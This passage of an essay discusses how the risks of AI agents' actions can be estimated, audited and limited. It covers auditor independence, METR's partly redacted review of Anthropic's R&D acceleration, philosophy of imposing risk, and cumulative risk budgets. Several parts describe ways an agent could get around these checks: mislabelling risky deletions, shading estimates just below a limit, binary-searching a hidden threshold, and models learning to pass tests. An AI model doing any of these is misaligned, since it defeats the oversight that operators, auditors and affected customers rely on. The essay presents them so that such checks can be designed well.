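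Unlike most outside parties, insurers lose money whether they underestimate or overestimate a risk. If an insurer prices the snapshot's risk at 0.1% when the truth is 2%, it collects $50 for a policy that costs it $1,000 on average. If it prices the risk at 5%, it loses the customer to a competitor. This incentive applies only to harms that lead to claims, so an insurer has no more reason than the operator to count losses that victims never trace to their cause.

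### Who hires the auditor

An auditor with no stake in the agent's task may still have an incentive to please whoever hired it. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report their two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

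The law already required these plants to have yearly environmental audits by outside firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers left about half the plants under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also tied these auditors' pay to their accuracy.

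Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

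The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks. Checking was also easier in this setting, because an engineer can verify a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney. Nobody can verify an estimate of the chance that a deletion goes wrong by repeating a measurement.

Letting an operator pick its assessor causes bias even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors estimate the expected harm of an agent's work, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of $200. If the operator asks all three and hires the one with the lowest figure, that figure will be $169 too low on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to assessors instead of plans, and assigning assessors at random removes it.

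### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies have recently let outsiders examine more than finished products. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The investigation did not cover the side effects of an agent's actions, but it is a well-documented case of an outsider checking a company's own estimate of a risk.

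METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

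Anthropic had published its own estimate in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

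The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause, according to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

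None of this proves that Anthropic skewed the figure on purpose. It had competing interests, since a low number kept it under the threshold while a high one might have attracted investors to a company about to sell shares. But a reader of the public report saw only which side of the threshold the company had put the figure on, much like a commander who sees only that a casualty estimate is under the cut-off.

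METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote, in a passage that Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

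The reason for the redactions may be sound, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the company being assessed decided what was too sensitive to publish. Another outside party with full access, such as a government body, could check the redacted evidence without publishing it.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
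|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund | Not Anthropic, though it supplied free use of its models |
| Who could check the result | No routine re-checks | Independent engineers, on a sample | Nobody outside could check the redacted evidence |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR falls short of independence in other ways. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR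 has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The November findings partly answer this criticism, because METR publicly questioned the company's account. It had done so before, when METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. These cases show that METR will report unwelcome findings, but they can't show how many problems it missed, or whether the company would keep inviting an assessor whose findings were more damaging.

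The terms of outside assessments have also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication altogether, but made no redactions. For the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft of the summary and that Anthropic could then edit it. A right to veto can influence an assessor even if the company never uses it. A reader who knows the terms can at least judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

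### Auditors at six companies by the end of 2026

Outside assessment is about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies face no penalty for missing that date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

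If each company hires and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the old system in Gujarat. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Random assignment would be difficult while few organisations have the necessary skills, but the companies could still use a central fund and have a second auditor re-check the work.

Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science cannot yet support the audits people are discussing, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could verify, there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests. If auditors have to rely on judgment, their independence matters more, since a second auditor who disagrees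 cannot prove the first one wrong. Cotra's objection applies less to ordinary collateral harm, because an auditor can check whether a deletion led to a reported loss and compare the result with the recorded probability.

### Work that outsiders can do in advance

An outside party can do much of the estimating before the agent starts and check the rest afterwards, though no auditor can assess 200 actions a night as they happen.

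An outside assessor can rate types of action in advance, for example by publishing how often people lose data when an agent deletes a stored copy that it did not make. A thousand operators with ten such deletions each would produce 10,000 cases in one night, though the assessor would still have to wait for losses to surface and allow for differences between companies. Operators have reasons to keep their losses quiet, so an insurer, which learns of them through claims, may get better data than a body that relies on voluntary reports. Separate software should decide which category an action belongs to, because an agent that could label a $50,000 snapshot a "temporary file" would get the low rating without changing the published ratings.

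Outsiders can also test the estimator. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In each, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. For an estimator of harm, a tester could prepare cases with known answers, such as copies of real storage systems in which some snapshots are in use, and compare the estimates with those answers. The tester should keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers will tune their models to the cases. A good result applies only to the version tested.

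An auditor can look for distorted estimates without knowing the true risks by checking whether the estimates cluster just below a limit. In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just below the legal limit was a sign of false reporting. Suppose an agent may delete anything with an estimated risk under 0.4%, and its records contain 90 estimates between 0.3% and 0.4% but only 10 between 0.4% and 0.5%. The auditor has no reason to expect true risks to drop off at a limit the operator chose, and so should ask what caused the drop. If the agent's estimates spread out again when the operator moves the limit without telling it, the limit was probably distorting them.

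An auditor can re-estimate the expected harm of a sample of past actions from the original facts, without seeing the agent's figures. A purely random sample wastes most of the effort. If an agent takes 6,000 actions a month and 60 of them are deletions, a random sample of 100 will contain one deletion on average. The auditor could instead examine all 60 deletions and 40 of the other 5,940 actions, then give each of the 40 a weight of 148.5 when calculating an overall error rate.

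Sampling can also deter an operator from understating harm. Suppose an operator gains $200 each time it uses a false estimate to justify a deletion, and the auditor checks 2% of deletions and recognises every false estimate among them. The operator stops gaining on average only if the penalty exceeds $200 / 0.02, or $10,000. If the auditor recognises only half of the false estimates it checks, the penalty must exceed $20,000. Where an auditor has no power to fine anyone, an insurer could raise the operator's premium by that much, or a customer could withdraw permission for the agent to delete anything without asking.

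## Who sets the weights and the acceptable risk

Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 0.3% chance that a customer still needs the old snapshot, with the same $200 saving and $50,000 loss as before. Even if that estimate is honest and well calibrated, operators could still reach different decisions.

| Operator's rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the $5,000 that the operator would have to pay | 200 − 0.003 × 5,000 = +$185 | Delete |
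| Count everyone's losses equally | 200 − 0.003 × 50,000 = +$50 | Delete |
| Count a customer's lost dollar twice | 200 − 2 × 0.003 × 50,000 = −$100 | Keep |
| Refuse any chance above 0.1% of a $50,000 loss | 0.3% is over the limit | Keep |

Somebody has to decide whose losses count, how heavily they count, and how much risk is acceptable.

People who agree on how bad every outcome is can also disagree about how much risk to accept. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a medical example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but a patient who values every year equally could reasonably choose either.

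It is less clear what someone else should do when choosing for the patient. That person could follow their own attitude to risk, apply a fixed standard, or defer to the patient's attitude. Lara Buchak finds it intuitive that we should defer if we know the patient's attitude, while Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious when choosing for others than those people would be for themselves.

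*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that an agent that writes emails in a user's name represents that user and should probably copy the user's attitude to risk. It compares other agents to investment funds, where experts design a few options and the client picks one. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. The broker did not offer an all-stock portfolio. An agent's developer could similarly offer a few risk settings and leave out reckless ones. A self-driving car, for example, should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 mph over the limit.

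### The moral proxy problem

A developer's choice of settings affects thousands of users, so the developer sees risk differently from any one of them. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. It might act for its individual user, or for a designer or regulator responsible for many copies.

Suppose an agent is disputing a bill for its user. It can accept a guaranteed refund of $40, or hold out for an even chance of $100 or nothing. A user who needs the money may reasonably prefer the $40, although holding out is worth $50 on average. The designer has to choose a policy that covers every case, and the table assumes that the cases are independent.

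| Cases | Total from always accepting | Average total from always holding out | Standard deviation | Chance that holding out brings in less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| 10 | $400 | $500 | $158 | 17% |
| 100 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $500 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $1,581 | About 1 in 10 billion |

Over 1,000 cases, the designer is almost certain to do better by holding out. Thoma makes the same point with an example about saving lives. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue. But over 100 such choices, a policy of always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

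Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If agents copy cautious users, the overall outcome will almost certainly be worse. If they follow the designer's view, they will make choices that users would reject even after careful thought, and companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma argues that holding users and designers jointly responsible does not avoid the choice, because an agent can't be both cautious and risk-neutral in the same case.

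### What the total hides

Designers can sometimes protect users from uneven outcomes by pooling money and sharing it out, but they can't do this with saved lives. When the agents hold out in all 1,000 disputes, about 500 users get nothing. The designer could instead collect the refunds and promise every user $45 whatever happens. The refunds would fall short of the promised $45,000 only about 0.07% of the time. Every user would get more than the certain $40, and the designer would keep about $5,000 on average.

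The total can also obscure who bears the losses. If an operator deletes 1,000 snapshots with a 0.3% risk each, it saves $200,000, and on average three customers lose $50,000 each. The net gain is $50,000, but the losses fall on customers who never agreed to the risk. Thoma deliberately sets aside how risks are distributed among people.

Her argument also assumes that the cases are independent, which may not hold when copies of one model handle them. If the bill disputes had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the total over 1,000 cases would rise from $1,581 to about $15,900. Holding out would then have about a one in four chance of bringing in less than accepting, if the total were roughly normally distributed. If every copy won or lost together, that chance would be 50%, the same as for a single user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives a similar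 example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because one fire could destroy them all.

### Imposing risk on people who have not agreed

An operator can ask its own users what risks they accept, but it cannot ask every stranger whose data an agent might damage. Patients can refuse to join a drug trial, but if everyone could veto every risk that other people create, nobody could drive a car through a town. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, says such a veto would create "a society of stalemates". Philosophers have proposed several tests of acceptable risk other than consent.

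Under **expected value maximisation**, an action is acceptable if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, whoever receives them. The main argument for this view is that results even out over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. The argument is weaker for a single choice between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. The first option has fewer expected deaths, but nobody can know which will turn out better.

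Hansson objects that the rule can be unfair to individuals. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. Sending in the only available repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas outside instead gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the rule requires the manager to send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse because sending him in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

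A defender of the rule can reply that the neighbours have not agreed to die either. Releasing the gas reduces the weighted total of expected deaths only if the repairman's death counts as more than 11 times as bad as a neighbour's. The defender could also count unfairness as a harm with its own weight, but somebody would have to choose that weight, and it could not be worked out from records of past gas leaks.

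**Justification to each person.** T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, so slight discomfort to ten million people can never add up to outweigh one person's death.

Risk makes contractualism harder to apply. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, a careful driver accidentally kills a pedestrian named Bob. If we judge after the accident, Bob has a stronger objection to allowing cars than anyone has to banning them. The same reasoning would forbid almost every useful activity. Scanlon favoured judging principles after the fact in his 1998 book, but he and most other contractualists now give at least some weight to people's prospects beforehand. Before the accident, Bob gains a lot from cars and faces only a tiny risk, so he could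 not reasonably reject a rule that allows driving.

But looking only at each person's prospects can make a harm that is sure to happen seem small. Suppose 100 people work in a field with a hidden mine. Only one other person can disarm it, and doing so would certainly give her pneumonia. If she refuses, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker faces a 1% risk of that injury, which is equivalent to a tenth of a case of pneumonia, so her objection outweighs any single worker's. On this view she may refuse, although everyone knows that one of the workers will suffer the greater harm.

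Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, raises a related objection with a hypothetical case. Ten million people live under flight paths, get no benefit from flying, and each have a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris. An airline could pay each of them 50 cents in advance, or pay $500,000 to each person who is injured. Both offers have an expected value of 50 cents per person, so a test based on prospects gives a risk-neutral person no reason to insist on the second. Yet it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that he is owed nothing beyond the 50 cents he was paid.

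One reply is that most people dislike risk and would insist on the $500,000. Endörfer answers that the airline could raise the advance payment until they accepted it, and an injured person would still receive far less than they lost. He argues that judging principles by the harm that somebody can be expected to suffer need not forbid flying, as long as victims are fully compensated. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* also concludes that contractualists should judge risks by outcomes instead of prospects.

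**Fair exchange of risks.** Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when something can override it. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because a stranger's driving does not benefit her, though she may gain from a system in which everybody may drive. People also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, a person might live near a factory whose product she never uses, while people elsewhere live near the factory that makes what she does use.

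A system could benefit everyone and still be unjust, for example if one class did all the dangerous work for a tiny share of the gains. Hansson therefore proposes that people may impose a risk on someone only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that also benefits that person.

One objection is that "equitable" is too vague to guide a decision. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail. A defender can add that even in its current form, the rule requires an operator to show that deletions do more good than harm in total and also to explain why this particular customer should bear the risk.

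Under the expected-value rule, the $50,000 total gain is enough to justify the 1,000 deletions, even without compensation. Endörfer's approach would require the operator to pay the three customers the $150,000 they lost. Hansson's rule would also require the operator to give customers a fair share of what remains, perhaps through lower storage fees. If the snapshots contained the only copies of family photographs, money might not make up for the loss, and the operator would have a stronger reason to ask first.

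### Separating the limit from the estimate

The weights and the acceptable risk depend on values, so it makes sense for accountable people to set them and for somebody else to estimate the probabilities and severities. The military's casualty cut-off value separates the tasks in this way. Officers disagree about how much harm is acceptable, which is a reason to settle who decides before a case arises.

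Some people with the authority to set a risk limit are not suited to setting it. Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. One clear candidate is an operator that decides to delete data and keeps the savings while a customer bears the loss. The customer could instead agree to a limit in the storage contract, or a regulator could set a minimum standard for customers with little bargaining power.

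The two tasks can't be separated completely, because estimators have to decide which unlikely possibilities to ignore. In his 2004 paper, Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is unloaded, until somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. Similarly, an estimator might ignore a rumour that the finance team uses old snapshots if $50 is at stake, but should investigate it if the loss could be $50,000. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also say how strong the evidence must be.

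The limit may also be lower than anyone can measure. Hansson explains that even good studies of a common fatal disease can miss an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100, while the most common proposals for a negligible risk are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. He suggests using safety factors to cover the difference. An operator with 3,000 deletions and no losses can be confident only that the risk of loss per deletion is below about 0.1%. If the limit is 0.001%, the operator would need an extra safeguard, such as a backup, that reduces the risk a hundredfold.

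An estimator who knows the limit can also adjust an estimate to fall below it. If the limit is 0.4%, lowering an honest estimate from 0.45% to 0.39% turns a refusal into permission. An auditor may notice if many estimates cluster just below the limit, but a single adjusted estimate looks normal.

Hiding the limit from the agent helps only for a while. If the agent knows the limit is between 0 and 1%, it can try an estimate of 0.5%, see whether the action passes, and keep halving the range. Ten tries would locate the limit to within 0.001 percentage points. Secrecy also prevents customers from seeing the limit and objecting to it.

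It may be better for small changes in the estimate to matter less. The operator could charge the team that wants the space for each deletion's expected harm. Lowering the estimate from 0.45% to 0.39% would then save the team only $30. A team could still gain by understating every risk, so somebody would have to compare the charges with actual losses.

### A budget for many small risks

A limit on each action does not control the total. If an agent makes 200 deletions with a 0.3% risk each, every one passes a 0.4% limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

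1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

The flight-path example has the same structure. A one-in-a-million risk seems negligible to each person, but among ten million people it leads to ten injuries on average.

A cumulative risk budget limits the total risk instead. Suppose the accountable person allows at most a 5% chance of losing needed data in a year. Software subtracts the estimated risk of each deletion from the 5%. After 16 deletions at 0.3% each, the agent has used 4.8% and cannot make another at that risk without permission. The agent can't get around the budget by splitting one risky job into many small ones, as long as the estimates for the parts are right.

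Adding up the risks works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(at least one loss) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This is true whether or not the events are independent, so the 5% limit holds even if the deletions fail together. But it limits only the chance of a loss, not its size. If one mistaken belief caused all 16 deletions to go wrong, the loss would be $800,000. The operator would need a separate limit on how much data the agent can delete before anyone has time to notice a mistake.

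A budget also gives the agent a reason to prefer actions that gain the most per unit of risk. A deletion that saves $200 at a 0.3% risk gains about $667 per percentage point of the budget, while one that saves $50 at a 0.01% risk gains $5,000 per point, so the agent should do the second first. The agent would also benefit from finding safer methods, such as taking a snapshot offline for a month before deleting it.

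A single total could still place all the risk on one customer. The operator could add a second limit of, say, 0.5% a year for each customer, which would allow only one deletion a year with a 0.3% risk from any customer's data. This comes closer to what contractualists and Hansson want, since it protects each person separately.

The budget must also account for the number of agents. If 1,000 operators run copies of the same agent and each has a 5% annual risk budget, the rules allow an average of up to 50 losses a year. Each operator may find its own risk acceptable while a designer or regulator finds the total too high, which is the moral proxy problem again. A regulator could set a total budget for all the copies and divide it among the operators.

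Finally, a budget limits risk only if the estimates that the software subtracts from it are accurate. An agent that halves every estimate can make about twice as many deletions, which raises the true risk to nearly 10%. A single operator that uses its whole budget expects one loss in 20 years, so it would need decades to notice a problem with the estimates. An outside party that collected reports from all 1,000 operators would expect about 50 losses in the first year, and 100 would be a strong sign that the estimates were too low or that many copies had made the same mistake.
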